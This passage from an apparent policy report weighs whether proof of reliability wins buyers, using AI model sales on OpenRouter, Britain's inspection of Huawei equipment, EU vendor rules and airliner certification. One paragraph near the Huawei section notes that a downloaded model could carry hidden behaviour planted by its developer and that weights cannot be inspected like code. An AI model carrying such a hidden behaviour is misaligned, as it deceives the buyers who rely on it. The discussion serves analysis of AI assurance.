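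Zhang and colleagues avoid some of this problem by following each model version over time. A leading version's revenue share halves within twelve weeks of its launch period and is down 96% after a year. New versions from other companies take about four-fifths of the lost share, while price competition explains almost none of it. So these buyers seem to leave mostly because something better has come out. The market grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, so the versions still on sale after that year earned about as much as before.

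Price matters here too, because new models give buyers more for their money. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of quality falls by about 70% a year, almost entirely because new models arrive and not because sellers cut the price of old ones. At that rate, a seller who charged 20% more for an assured model would be charging what the same quality cost about two months earlier. Some buyers would surely accept that, but the higher price would be harder to justify if checking the model also delayed its release by several months.

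### Users and profits

Token counts and downloads don't measure spending. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on OpenRouter by spending, at $25 million a month, but only about fourth by tokens, according to Codesota. It processed 2.4 trillion tokens, while a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi processed 5.5 trillion at about $1.50 per million, or roughly $8 million in total.

On 30 November 2026 Google's models overtook Anthropic's as the biggest earners on OpenRouter, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). DeepSeek had led by tokens for weeks. Between early January and mid-November paid tokens rose 44-fold but spending rose only 7.6-fold, because the average price per token fell by 83%. Much of the growth that put Chinese models ahead came from very cheap tokens.

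Olander expects the United States to keep the profits while China gets the users. He compares this to the phone market, where by his account Apple takes 90% of the profits with a minority of the users. Open weights make such a split more likely. If anyone can host a model, hosts compete until the price is close to the cost of running it, and the developer may get nothing. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developers. Olander thinks the companies around the models, such as Huawei and ZTE, may do well by selling equipment and support.

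Chinese developers are trying to earn more from their models. Bresnick and colleagues report that Moonshot requires companies with more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms with it if they serve its Kimi K3 model. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes several strategies for turning open-weight adoption into business but considers their long-term viability uncertain. The House Homeland Security Committee says that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support. If so, today's prices and the adoption that depends on them may not last.

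One weakness of the Apple comparison is that Apple's customers tend to stay, while a leading model on OpenRouter loses half its revenue share in about three months. High customer spending also doesn't guarantee profit, because American developers must keep paying for new models to hold their position. American companies clearly have the larger share of spending on OpenRouter's most expensive work, but it is too early to say whether they will keep the profits.

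Companies and governments may judge success abroad differently. A company needs revenue to pay for audits, but a government that wants influence may care more about users, and Lu and Winter-Levy warn that the first supplier of a country's AI infrastructure can be hard to dislodge.

### Whether buyers turned proof down

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, believes that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to get a lower upfront cost. He was commenting on the House report (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). But the report includes evidence that companies did check the models. DoorDash downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the committees reviewed internal evaluation records. Airbnb kept its models on American servers. The companies did their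 own checks, on their own work, and could quickly drop most of the models if the results were disappointing.

Customers could also hardly have rejected proven reliability, because nobody has offered it. Before late 2026, a company that wanted a downloadable model near the top of the rankings had mostly Chinese models to choose from, and none of the options came with the kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose. The alternative was usually a closed American model that cost more. A company that picked Qwen over Claude was choosing a lower price, open weights and somewhat weaker performance together, so its choice is almost no evidence of what it would have paid for proof of reliability.

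The cost of testing doesn't explain why Claude is more expensive than DeepSeek. Wilson estimates that a set of safety tests costs $235,000. Spread over the 65 trillion tokens that DeepSeek's busiest model processed in one week on OpenRouter, that comes to less than half a cent per million tokens. A thorough audit would cost far more, and a small developer would have far fewer tokens to spread it over. But developers could do a good deal of testing on popular models without making them expensive. The price gap exists mainly for other reasons, such as what customers will pay for a stronger model.

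It is unclear who would pay to audit an open-weight model. If the developer paid, competing hosts would sell the audited model without sharing the cost. The developer might do better to audit only the version it hosts itself, which would give customers a reason to buy from it directly.

The adoption figures support the view that price and openness decide which model buyers choose where mistakes do little harm and buyers can do their own testing. Customer service and much programming fit that description. The figures don't test the claim about hospitals, banks and power grids, because they don't separate these buyers from the rest. The House committees want the government to support an American open-weight model that could compete with the Chinese ones. If such a model had independent assurance of its reliability and was similar to Qwen in price and quality, but foreign buyers with a lot at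 stake still chose Qwen, that would be strong evidence that they don't value proof of reliability.

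## The view that trust in the supplier's government decides

If cautious buyers chose an assured American model over Qwen, the reason could be the assurance or just a preference for an American supplier over a Chinese one. Some people think this kind of preference decides such choices. They argue that a bank or ministry cares most about which government can give orders to the company, and that no test of the product can make up for distrust of that government.

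The fullest evidence comes from the dispute over Huawei, a private Chinese company and the world's largest supplier of telecom equipment. For ten years Britain had security-cleared experts inspect Huawei's products and report on them. In July 2020 Britain banned Huawei from its 5G mobile networks, two months after the United States tightened its sanctions on the company.

### Why a good test result may not be enough

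Phone networks need regular maintenance, usually from the company that made the equipment. *The “Huawei Saga” in Europe revisited* (Rühlig, 2025) explains that Huawei's critics worry that a government able to direct the company could threaten to withhold maintenance during a political crisis, and that its security services might use the equipment to spy. Either could happen years after the equipment had fairly passed its tests.

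Huawei answers that its employees own almost all of it, unlike ZTE, a state-owned Chinese rival. Rühlig doubts that this makes Huawei independent. The Communist Party can steer private companies through subsidies, government contracts and party cells inside the firm. Article 7 of China's Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support national intelligence work, and a company that objected could not appeal to an independent court. Huawei has reportedly received as much as $75 billion in state support over 25 years. Its employees elect the people who govern the company, but outsiders can't see how candidates are nominated, and a trade union runs the share scheme.

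Suppose a country is choosing between two suppliers of network equipment. It expects faults to cost €30 million a year with supplier A and €50 million with supplier B. It also thinks there is a 1% chance each year that A's government will use the equipment against it, which would cost €5 billion. That risk adds an average of €50 million a year, bringing A's expected cost to €80 million, compared with €50 million for B. Even if an audit led A to remove every fault, the two would only be level. If the chance of interference is 0.2%, the risk adds €10 million and A is the better choice. Laboratory tests can measure the faults but can't determine whether the chance of interference is 1% or 0.2%.

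Huawei's defenders say the chance is low because nobody has shown that it has ever happened. Rühlig cites France's cyber security chief, who said in January 2020 that there was no smoking gun in Europe. Rühlig also sees little reason to think that Huawei itself wants to serve political ends. This is some reason for a low estimate, but the critics mainly worry about a serious conflict with China, and Europe's Huawei equipment has not yet been through one.

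### How Britain inspected Huawei

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the British government. Huawei owned and paid for the centre. The government took control of much else about it to avoid the distrust that bond-rating agencies face because the companies they rate pay them.

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sponsored the staff's security clearances, which had to be at the same level as those of intelligence service members. GCHQ also led the hiring of the director. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016*, in the most recent competition a senior GCHQ official chaired the interview panel, which included a Huawei executive, and Huawei ratified the panel's choice. The centre struggled to find staff, receiving 359 applications between April and December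 2015 and making 12 offers. It had about 30 staff then and 39 at the end of 2019.

The government set up the oversight board in 2014, with a GCHQ official as chair, a Huawei executive as deputy, and members from government and the phone companies. Every year the board commissioned the accountants Ernst & Young, at the government's expense, to check that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. The 2019 audit found only small lapses, including three cases in which Huawei received a report before the government and phone companies did. Ernst & Young did not judge the quality of the technical work, which GCHQ reviewed.

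The centre's staff examined Huawei's source code, evaluating both single products and the combinations that particular phone companies were running. They completed 27 product evaluations in 2017, 39 in 2018 and 42 in 2019, aiming to cover every relevant product in Britain at least once every two years. They sent their findings to the government, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could delay giving Huawei the full details until Britain had protected itself, and they did this in 2019.

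Inspecting source code is useful only if the equipment runs that same code. A build process turns source code into a binary, the version that machines run, and the inspectors wanted to rebuild Huawei's binaries themselves and compare the results. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* describes a build process so disorderly that the inspectors could not be sure they had examined the software in British networks. By the end of 2019 they had matched eight builds, but each still needed special work, so after nine years one of the world's most demanding inspection programmes could not routinely confirm that it was examining the right software.

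### From satisfied to "limited assurance"

In 2016 the oversight board told the government's National Security Adviser that the centre had provided assurance that risks from Huawei's role in critical networks were "sufficiently mitigated".

In 2018 the board lowered its assessment to "limited assurance" that the long-term risks could be managed. It repeated this in 2019, when it found that Huawei had made no material progress on the previous year's problems. The inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies during 2018. Many were basic, such as default passwords and memory errors that an attacker could reach from a public network. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board called this a proposed budget for activities that Huawei had yet to specify.

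The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, which covers work done in 2019, kept the verdict at "limited assurance" and noted limited progress. Inspectors had found critical flaws in equipment that connects homes and offices, and Huawei introduced another major flaw while fixing them. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, then made Huawei rewrite all the code. Many circuit boards in British networks also depended on an outdated operating system from another company, and Huawei and the phone companies had updated or replaced only 17% of them by December 2019.

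In both the 2019 and 2020 reports, the NCSC judged that the defects resulted from poor engineering rather than Chinese state interference, and warned that a range of attackers could exploit them. The inspectors found no evidence for the worst suspicion about Huawei, but showed that its products were less dependable than they should have been. Their findings also mean that a friendly home government is not enough to make a network safe, since a hostile state can exploit careless code from any supplier.

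The falling verdicts don't prove that Huawei's products got worse. The centre evaluated ten products in 2015 and 42 in 2019, and its tools improved. The NCSC attributed the rise in reported flaws in 2019 to better inspection and some especially poor components, not to a further decline in quality.

The reports also don't show that Huawei was worse than its rivals. Britain had no comparable centre for Ericsson of Sweden or Nokia of Finland, so the board compared Huawei with good industry practice, not with its rivals' code. Anyone choosing between the three could read pages of detail about Huawei's faults and almost nothing equivalent about the others. An AI developer that opens itself to inspectors before its competitors do risks looking worse for the same reason. Buyers would need to understand that a product with many known faults can be better than one whose faults are unknown. The board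 made a similar point when it said it could offer even limited assurance only because the centre's work had made the defects fairly well understood.

### What came before the ban

By January 2020 the board had published two "limited assurance" verdicts, but the government still decided that month to let Huawei stay in 5G. It classed the company as a high-risk vendor, kept it out of the core, which controls the whole network, and limited it to 35% of the radio access network (the masts and radio equipment that connect to phones).

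American sanctions were meanwhile making inspection harder. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which stops companies from supplying listed firms with American technology without a licence. The centre was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, so its orders for testing tools were delayed. Huawei also began replacing American components. The inspectors would need to analyse the new hardware in much more detail, and the board warned that this could limit how many products they could cover and so how many Britain could use.

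In May 2020 the United States went further by restricting foreign factories from using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. The NCSC reviewed the effects and concluded that it could no longer be confident of managing the risks from Huawei's future equipment. On 14 July the British government told phone companies to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

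Britain's official reason for banning Huawei was that sanctions would make its future products too hard to check. This gives some support to people who believe in verification, since the government treated inspection as a condition of access. Others think the technical reason was a convenient justification for a political decision. The United States had been pressing its allies to drop Huawei, many of the government's own members of parliament wanted a ban, and relations with China were getting worse over Hong Kong. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the public record doesn't show how much weight ministers gave to each.

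Under either explanation, new evidence about Huawei's existing defects did not cause the change. The board published no report between January and July, and its 2020 report states that it had no input into that year's decisions. Instead, the conduct of governments changed in those six months.

The American government had more influence on the timing than the Chinese one. Supporters of this view usually focus on the government a supplier answers to, but the Huawei case suggests that buyers should also ask which other governments control the supplier's parts. The board thought that the Entity List had probably limited Huawei's access to support for that outdated operating system, which exposed British networks to American policy through their Chinese equipment. Anthropic's foreign customers faced a similar risk more directly in 2026, when the brief American ban cut off their access to Fable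 5.

### What happened to Huawei's sales

The ban moved sales in Britain from Huawei to its rivals. In 2026 VodafoneThree chose Ericsson for its new 5G core under an agreement worth 12.5 billion Swedish kronor, and Virgin Media O2 picked Nokia to modernise its 5G radio network (Shabeer, 2026, *Ericsson vs Nokia vs Huawei vs Samsung vs ZTE*). Ericsson and Nokia didn't need better proof of reliability than Huawei to win this work, because they came from countries that Britain trusted and Huawei could not bid.

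Huawei has done much better elsewhere. Dell'Oro Group, a market research firm, estimates each supplier's share of revenue across six kinds of telecom equipment. Kizhakedath (2025), in *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market*, reports these figures for the first half of 2025:

| Supplier | World | Excluding China | Excluding North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 31% | 21% | 40% |
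| Nokia | 13% | 17% | 12% |
| Ericsson | 12% | 16% | 9% |
| ZTE | 10% | 4% | 14% |

Huawei was the largest supplier even outside China. Its 21% share there understates how well it does where it can compete, because that market includes North America, where it sells almost nothing. The gap between its 31% share worldwide and its 40% share outside North America implies that North America is a little over a fifth of the world market. Dell'Oro puts North America and China together at slightly more than half, which makes China nearly 30%. These figures give Huawei about 30% of the market outside both.

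Huawei's share excluding North America reached a record 41% in 2025, according to Dell'Oro findings published in Signal Integrity Journal (2026). IEEE ComSoc's *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates* (2026) reports that Huawei gained share outside China in the first half of 2026, while Ericsson and Nokia together lost about three percentage points. Part of this shift came from the mix of products, because spending grew fastest on the optical and routing equipment that connects AI data centres, and the suppliers depend on that equipment to different degrees. Huawei's gain is therefore not good evidence that distrustful customers changed their minds.

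In *Telecom equipment market rebounds* (RCR Wireless News, 2025), Stefan Pongratz of Dell'Oro said that Huawei's overall share had risen by about three points since the United States began trying to restrain it, although the market open to it had shrunk. That figure includes China, where American pressure gave Huawei's customers no reason to leave.

In radio equipment, which has been at the centre of the security dispute, Ericsson rather than Huawei was the largest supplier outside China in 2025, according to Omdia research reported in TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn* (2026). Huawei's overall lead outside China therefore comes from its other products as well as its radio equipment.

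Huawei seems to have lost far fewer sales to published defects than to bans. Any phone company could read the oversight board's reports, yet Huawei kept roughly 30% of the market outside China and North America. The trade journalist Ray Le Maistre writes in TelecomTV's *Huawei still the one to catch in global telco tech sector* (2026) that network executives rate Huawei's technology very highly and usually want it as a key supplier where the rules allow, even if they won't say so publicly.

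British phone companies did much the same. In 2019, the year after the board first lowered its verdict, all four had Huawei 5G base stations in their networks. The inspectors had to examine five different versions of the software.

Three things weaken this as evidence that buyers ignore defects. Most European operators built their first 5G networks by upgrading their 4G equipment, so switching suppliers would have been expensive for those with Huawei's 4G masts. British operators also received the centre's detailed findings, so they could guard against particular faults while still using the equipment. Outside Britain, cheap credit may have outweighed worries about quality, as Chinese state banks have reportedly lent $30 billion to Huawei's customers.

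Huawei also never got a clean report, so nobody knows whether one would have prevented the ban. But the inspections probably helped the company a lot for most of their ten years, because they gave the government a way to let a distrusted supplier into critical networks. This fits the suggestion in Dranove and Jin's review that favourable evidence may help sellers most when they lack a strong reputation. Huawei kept that access even when the results turned bad, and lost it only when the government changed its mind.

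### Europe's attempt to remove high-risk vendors

Other European countries found it harder to act on their distrust. Germany did not decide on its rules for Chinese 5G equipment until July 2024. Rühlig considers the decision largely symbolic, although the press reported it as a ban. He expects Chinese suppliers to keep about 60% of Germany's radio access network until at least 2028.

German ministers had to weigh foreign threats as well as the security of their networks. China's ambassador warned in 2019 of "consequences" if Germany excluded Huawei, and German car makers sell many cars in China. The American ambassador threatened that the United States would stop sharing intelligence if Germany kept Huawei, but it never did. China's power made Germans wary of Huawei but also made the company risky to remove, so a powerful home government can help a supplier as well as harm it.

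On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed a common rule in its revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The Commission, or any three member states, could ask for a joint assessment of supply chain risks. The EU could formally name a foreign country as a cyber security risk and then treat suppliers with ties to it as high-risk. Mobile operators would have 36 months after the list of high-risk suppliers was published to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of the network, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The rule would have written the view that trust in the supplier's government decides into European law, since a company could be listed because of where it came from.

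The Commission estimated that replacing the equipment would cost about €10–13 billion. GSMA, the association of mobile operators, put the cost at €30–40 billion. The Commission had reason to estimate low because it wanted its proposal to pass, while GSMA had reason to estimate high because its members would pay. The estimates may also depend heavily on how they treat equipment that operators would have replaced in the next few years anyway.

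The Commission's total may be too low. Drei, one of Austria's three main mobile operators, says a large-scale replacement would cost it several hundred million euros. Austria has about 2% of the EU's population. If one operator in each member state faced the same cost per inhabitant, the total would already be at least €10 billion. But Drei has the same interest as GSMA, and some countries have much less Chinese equipment left to remove.

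In late November, member states reportedly dropped the power to name countries because they feared China would retaliate against their trade. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, reports that regulators could still ban individual companies or order the removal of their equipment, and that Huawei remains a target. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the change. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argued that refusing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

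The retreat formally makes the supplier's government less decisive, but officials may still put Huawei on a list of high-risk companies mainly because it is Chinese. It is more telling that 27 governments shared a worry about China, yet many hesitated to act on it when they expected that doing so would harm them.

### Operators ask for certification

Many companies that buy the equipment want a different rule. Anja Tretbar-Bustorf of Magenta Telekom, another large Austrian operator, told Xinhua that Europe should protect its networks through "clear security requirements, effective controls and objective certification" (*Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines*, 2026). She opposed excluding manufacturers solely because of their origin. Drei asked for objective technical criteria and for EU rules that build on Austria's existing ones.

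Both companies wanted a certificate that would let them keep using the Chinese components they already had. Neither was offering to pay more for certified equipment, so their complaints are weak support for the idea that customers want proof. Xinhua, China's state news agency, had its own reasons to publish the complaints, but they are believable because the companies clearly had an interest in avoiding a large bill.

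Magenta's case also shows that national approval may give a buyer little protection. Austria's telecom regulator had approved the components in Magenta's network, but the company still faced the prospect of having to remove them under EU law. If a government is worried about who could give orders to the supplier, passing a technical test does not resolve that worry, so an operator could pay for certification and still lose the equipment.

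Governments can reduce the danger without settling how much they trust China. Rühlig wants Europe to prepare for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, by using a greater variety of suppliers, strengthening encryption and depending less on high-risk vendors. In the example of the two suppliers, if the country splits its network so that interference would cost €1 billion instead of €5 billion, the expected loss at a 1% chance falls from €50 million a year to €10 million. Cutting the chance to 0.2% would achieve the same improvement. An inspector can check whether a network would keep working without one supplier, but nobody can check what Beijing will decide in a crisis.

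Buyers of AI can reduce their dependence on a supplier more easily than phone companies can. Airbnb, for example, can keep running its copies of Qwen without Alibaba. But a downloaded model could still contain behaviour that its developer hid in it. The inspectors who examined Huawei's equipment could read source code that people had written, whereas nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights in the same way. An equally determined inspection of a Chinese model would therefore probably leave more room for distrust of its developer's government.

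## Where regulators demand proof: aircraft certification

In most countries, airlines may only fly aircraft models that a major regulator has approved, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Recorder. The two main regulators are the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Aviation is therefore a good test of the claim that proof of reliability wins customers, and Nguyen cites it as a precedent for AI. Aviation's history strongly suggests that manufacturers without an accepted certificate struggle to sell abroad. There is much less evidence that manufacturers with better proof win customers from certified rivals.

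### How an airliner gets its certificate

A type certificate covers a design, and regulators oversee the factories separately. EASA's *Aircraft certification* describes four steps. First, the manufacturer presents the design, and the aircraft must meet the safety and environmental rules in force on the day of the application. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show that the aircraft meets each requirement, including any for new or unusual features. EASA must accept this plan and decides how closely to be involved.

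In the third and longest step, the manufacturer carries out the plan using analysis, simulation, flight tests and ground tests. Ground tests check, for example, that the structure can withstand bird strikes and years of repeated stress. EASA's experts read the documents and watch some of the tests, paying more attention to riskier areas. If they are satisfied, EASA closes its investigation and issues the certificate. The process usually takes five to seven years for a large aircraft, according to EASA's *From idea to the sky*.

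Aircraft manufacturers do most of their own testing, as AI developers do. But they can't choose the requirements or decide what counts as meeting them, and they can't deliver aircraft to airlines until the regulator is satisfied.

### How a second regulator checks the first

A country doesn't have to accept another country's type certificate. Governments sign agreements that let a second regulator validate it by checking some of the work and then issuing its own certificate. The EU and China have had such an agreement since 2020, and its terms are in the Council of the European Union's *Agreement on Civil Aviation Safety* (2018).

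If COMAC, China's state-owned aircraft manufacturer, wants European approval for an aircraft, it applies to EASA through the Chinese regulator. EASA uses the European standards in force when COMAC applied in China and can add conditions for novel features, but it must not ask more of a Chinese aircraft than of a similar European one. It should rely on Chinese tests and inspections as far as practicable. EASA can issue its certificate only after the Chinese regulator has issued its own and confirmed that the aircraft meets the European requirements, and COMAC has resolved every issue EASA raised.

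How much EASA checks depends on the Chinese regulator's record, EASA's experience of working with it, the design and the manufacturer. EASA scrutinizes the first aircraft in each category more closely, especially the Chinese regulator's methods. It will rely on the Chinese regulator more as that regulator builds up successful experience (EASA, 2021). EASA also said that it would not automatically accept China's certificate for the C919, COMAC's largest airliner, and would have to validate it first.

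China and the EU don't yet rely on each other equally. Each automatically accepts the other's minor design changes. China also accepts many major changes to European aircraft without technical checks, while EASA validates major changes to Chinese ones. Either side can act immediately if it sees a reasonable risk to safety, but it must explain why in writing within 15 working days.

This shows how governments can deal with part of the distrust that damaged Huawei. European inspectors can check whether Chinese inspectors are competent and, if they are, repeat less of their work, though they still can't find out what Beijing would do in a crisis.

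A certification agreement between two countries does not guarantee that either will certify the other's aircraft. The United States and China have had such an agreement since 2005, and AIN's *U.S., China Take Step Forward in Cert Cooperation* (2017) reports that they later signed detailed procedures. But according to Fortune (2024), by March 2024 the FAA had not certified COMAC's smaller jet, then called the ARJ21, which had been in commercial use since 2016.

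### The C919's wait for European approval

The C919 is a single-aisle airliner that competes with the Airbus A320neo and the Boeing 737 MAX. China certified it in September 2022, and it carried its first paying passengers in May 2023. Its maker, COMAC, hoped for European approval in 2025, but in April of that year EASA's executive director, Florian Guillermet, told the French magazine L'Usine Nouvelle that it would take another three to six years, or until between 2028 and 2031. He also said COMAC was not seeking FAA approval.

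By then EASA had been working with COMAC for about four years, so the process would take seven to ten years in total. That is longer than EASA usually needs for a large aircraft, even though the C919 already had a Chinese certificate. The extra scrutiny for a first validation probably explains part of the difference.

European test pilots were flying the C919 in Shanghai by January 2026. In July, Chen (2026), in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*, reported that the flights, which included deliberate spins and stalls, were beginning to wrap up. Two unnamed people told Chen that the pilots had found no major hardware risks, but warned that certification was not imminent. Flight tests are part of the third of EASA's four certification steps. The oldest C919s were also having their first deep maintenance, which should help show how well the aircraft lasts (Chen,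 2026, *China’s first C919s get critical ‘C-checks’ as European regulators watch*).

China's government seems to want EASA's certificate for the C919 badly. *Le C919 contre l'A320* (Noude, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Chinese regulator withheld approvals for Airbus deliveries for several months to make EASA hurry. Nearly 20 aircraft were stuck, and Airbus had its weakest first quarter for deliveries since 2009. Airbus's chief executive acknowledged only an "administrative" problem, and EASA did not announce a new timetable. Airlines outside Europe value EASA's approval because they think EASA judges aircraft on their merits, so they would have less reason to trust the certificate if China forced EASA to issue it.

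### Where COMAC sells without it

By July 2026 COMAC had delivered 37 C919s, all to Chinese airlines. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted in January 2025 that many people saw such orders as directed by the state. In August 2026 the C919 made its first scheduled international flight, from Beijing to Ulan Bator in Mongolia, according to Xinhua's *China's Homegrown C919 Aircraft Completes 1st International Commercial Flight* (2026), but the operator was a Chinese airline. In 2023 the most likely first foreign customer was Gallop Air, a Chinese-backed start-up in Brunei that planned to buy 30 Chinese aircraft for $2 billion, possibly including some C919s, according to FlightGlobal. Leeham News' *How good is the COMAC C919?* pointed out that Brunei's regulator would have to accept the Chinese certificate before COMAC could deliver any C919s.

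COMAC has done better with the ARJ21, a jet with about 90 seats that it now calls the C909. Wu (2026), in *Beyond Western Validation*, counts nine in service with airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam, where they have carried more than 700,000 passengers. Regulators in these countries accept Chinese approval, but on their own terms. Indonesia asked for emergency evacuation demonstrations and 100 hours of proving flights. Laos issued its own acceptance certificate. In Vietnam, a Chinese airline supplies the aircraft, crews and maintenance, so the local airline takes little risk. Air Cambodia ordered ten C909s in July 2026 with options for ten more, according to Travel Extra's *Air Cambodia orders 10+10 C909s from COMAC* (2026). Thailand signed a memorandum in November on accepting Chinese-approved aviation products.

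These sales are some evidence that a supplier can sell abroad without the leading regulators' approval if it has friendly governments and cheap finance. But nine aircraft is a small number, and Wu notes that COMAC's entry relied on state policy and Chinese capital and has yet to face open-market demand. COMAC also has to get approval separately in each country, whereas if it had European approval, many regulators could base their own on it.

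A larger airline has more reason to wait. In *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred* (Chen, 2026), Bryan Foong, who runs the airline business of Malaysia Airlines' parent company, said that Malaysia and the other countries his airline flies to must accept the C919's certificate. He saw possible openings for the aircraft in 2035 or later. An airline that flies only short domestic routes needs just one regulator's approval, but each foreign destination adds another regulator, and most of them look to EASA or the FAA.

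### What the missing certificate costs

Aviation Today's *Global Avionics Round-Up from Aircraft Value News (AVN)* reported in October 2025 that market values for the C919 outside China were sharply below those of its two rivals, while the same aircraft traded at a premium inside China. Chinese airlines have trouble getting enough Western aircraft, which supports the C919's price at home. The main problem abroad is that a leasing company can't easily move a C919 to another customer.

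Suppose a leasing company rents out a jet for $300,000 a month and thinks there is a 5% chance each year that the airline will fail. If it needs three months to place a widely certified jet with another airline, it loses an average of $45,000 a year. If it needs 18 months to place a C919, because few countries accept it, it loses $270,000. The difference is about 6% of the annual rent. The airline is unlikely to pay more for a less proven aircraft, so the leasing company will offer the manufacturer less. It will also worry about the aircraft's resale price.

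COMAC's lower price has not overcome this. Fulcrum's *COMAC's C919 in Southeast Asia* cites estimates of $90–100 million for a C919 and $111 million for an A320neo, a discount of 10 to 19%. The gap may be smaller in practice. The South China Morning Post's *China's C919 jet sold for higher price in latest deal* gives COMAC's list price in a later deal with Air China as $108 million, though the airline paid less. Fulcrum adds that many insurers and lenders favour aircraft with Western certificates, so in aviation they behave as Nguyen expects, which they have not done so far in AI.

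The lack of a certificate is only one reason why foreign airlines have not bought the C919. COMAC makes very few of them, and delivered 16 in 2025, according to Air Data News' *Asian airlines see COMAC C919 as an option to A320 and 737*. CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* reports that the company's total deliveries fell 35% in 2026 as trade tensions with the United States restricted its supply of Western engines and avionics. Airlines also want spare parts and mechanics nearby. Even with EASA approval, COMAC would have few aircraft to sell abroad and little support to offer with them.

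### Mitsubishi's SpaceJet

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, a Japanese engineering company, spent about ¥1 trillion ($7.6 billion) on a regional jet that never obtained a type certificate. It launched the project in 2008 and planned to deliver the first aircraft in 2013. The jet, later named the SpaceJet, would have been Japan's first home-built airliner since the 1960s. Mitsubishi postponed delivery six times. In 2017 it announced a two-year delay to rearrange the electronics and wiring so that an explosion or flood in one place would not disable the aircraft, as certification required.

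Mitsubishi suspended most of the work in October 2020, after its test aircraft had flown more than 3,900 hours, and ended the project in February 2023. It said some of the technology had become outdated and it was struggling to get the cooperation it needed from foreign partners. The aircraft also didn't suit the American market, where agreements between airlines and pilots' unions limit the size of regional jets. Continuing towards certification would have cost more than the likely sales could justify. The company admitted it had not understood the certification process well enough.

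Nobody showed that the SpaceJet was unsafe. Mitsubishi was an experienced engineering company that made large parts for Boeing, but it had little recent experience of proving to regulators that a complete airliner was safe. This complicates the idea, taken from Spence, that proof works when it costs careless sellers more, because certification also cost more for a careful newcomer. Established manufacturers gained because they already knew how to get through the process. A strict certificate for AI could similarly favour developers with experience of regulators over equally careful ones without it.

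Mitsubishi earned nothing from its many hours of test flying, because airlines can't use an aircraft until it meets every certification requirement. An AI developer that doesn't finish an audit can usually still sell its model, so it risks much less by starting one.

### How the 737 MAX lost its approval

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. The FAA had approved it as a modification of a design it first certified in 1967, and other regulators had accepted the FAA's decision. The MAX had a new software function, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but let the aircraft keep flying. In March 2019 an Ethiopian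 Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, the EU followed a day later, and the FAA waited another day. The crashes damaged confidence in the FAA as well as in Boeing, partly because the agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

The FAA's loss of credibility made foreign regulators much warier of its approvals. EASA would normally have accepted much of the FAA's work on a repaired American aircraft, but this time it insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself, examined the wider flight control system and sent its own pilots to fly the aircraft. The FAA cleared the MAX in November 2020. EASA followed in January 2021 with some conditions of its own, such as allowing European pilots to switch off a false stall warning that could distract them. China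 approved the aircraft again only in December 2021, and its airlines did not resume flying it until January 2023, according to Fortune (2023).

Boeing delivered 380 aircraft in 2019, down from 806 the year before. In January 2020 it estimated that the grounding would cost $18.6 billion, including $8.3 billion in compensation to airlines. A year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA, although much of that was compensation it had already counted.

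Airlines were less wary than regulators. Customers cancelled more than 600 MAX orders in 2020, out of roughly 4,600 outstanding when the grounding began, and Boeing removed several hundred more from its backlog because it doubted the sales would go through. Not all of these losses reflected distrust, since the pandemic had left airlines with too many aircraft and the long delay let many of them cancel without penalty. IAG, the owner of British Airways, signed a letter of intent for 200 MAXs in June 2019, while the aircraft was still grounded. Ryanair ordered 75 more in December 2020, and United ordered 200 in June 2021.

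This doesn't mean that these airlines didn't care about safety. They could not fly the MAX until regulators had approved the repairs, and by then several authorities had examined it far more closely than they normally examine a modified aircraft. Leaving Boeing was also difficult. Airbus had sold most of its production for years ahead, and an airline that changes manufacturer has to retrain its pilots and mechanics. Boeing probably offered generous discounts too.

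Boeing lost more market share in China. By early 2026 Airbus said it held about 55% of the Chinese market, according to China Daily's *China Southern orders 137 Airbus aircraft as travel demand grows* (2026). The long grounding contributed, but trade disputes between China and the United States also pushed Chinese airlines away from Boeing, and the two effects are hard to separate.

### Whether a better safety record wins customers

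Manufacturers need a type certificate to sell an aircraft, but it gives them no advantage over other companies that have one. The A320neo and the 737 MAX both have European and American approval, so an airline choosing between them compares things like fuel use, price and delivery dates. The certificate records only that a design met the requirements, so a manufacturer that comfortably exceeded them gets the same document as one that only just passed. Consumer Reports, by contrast, ranked cars against each other, which gave the Japanese manufacturers an advantage. If AI buyers want proof that distinguishes between good sellers, a scale like the four audit levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would work better than a pass mark.

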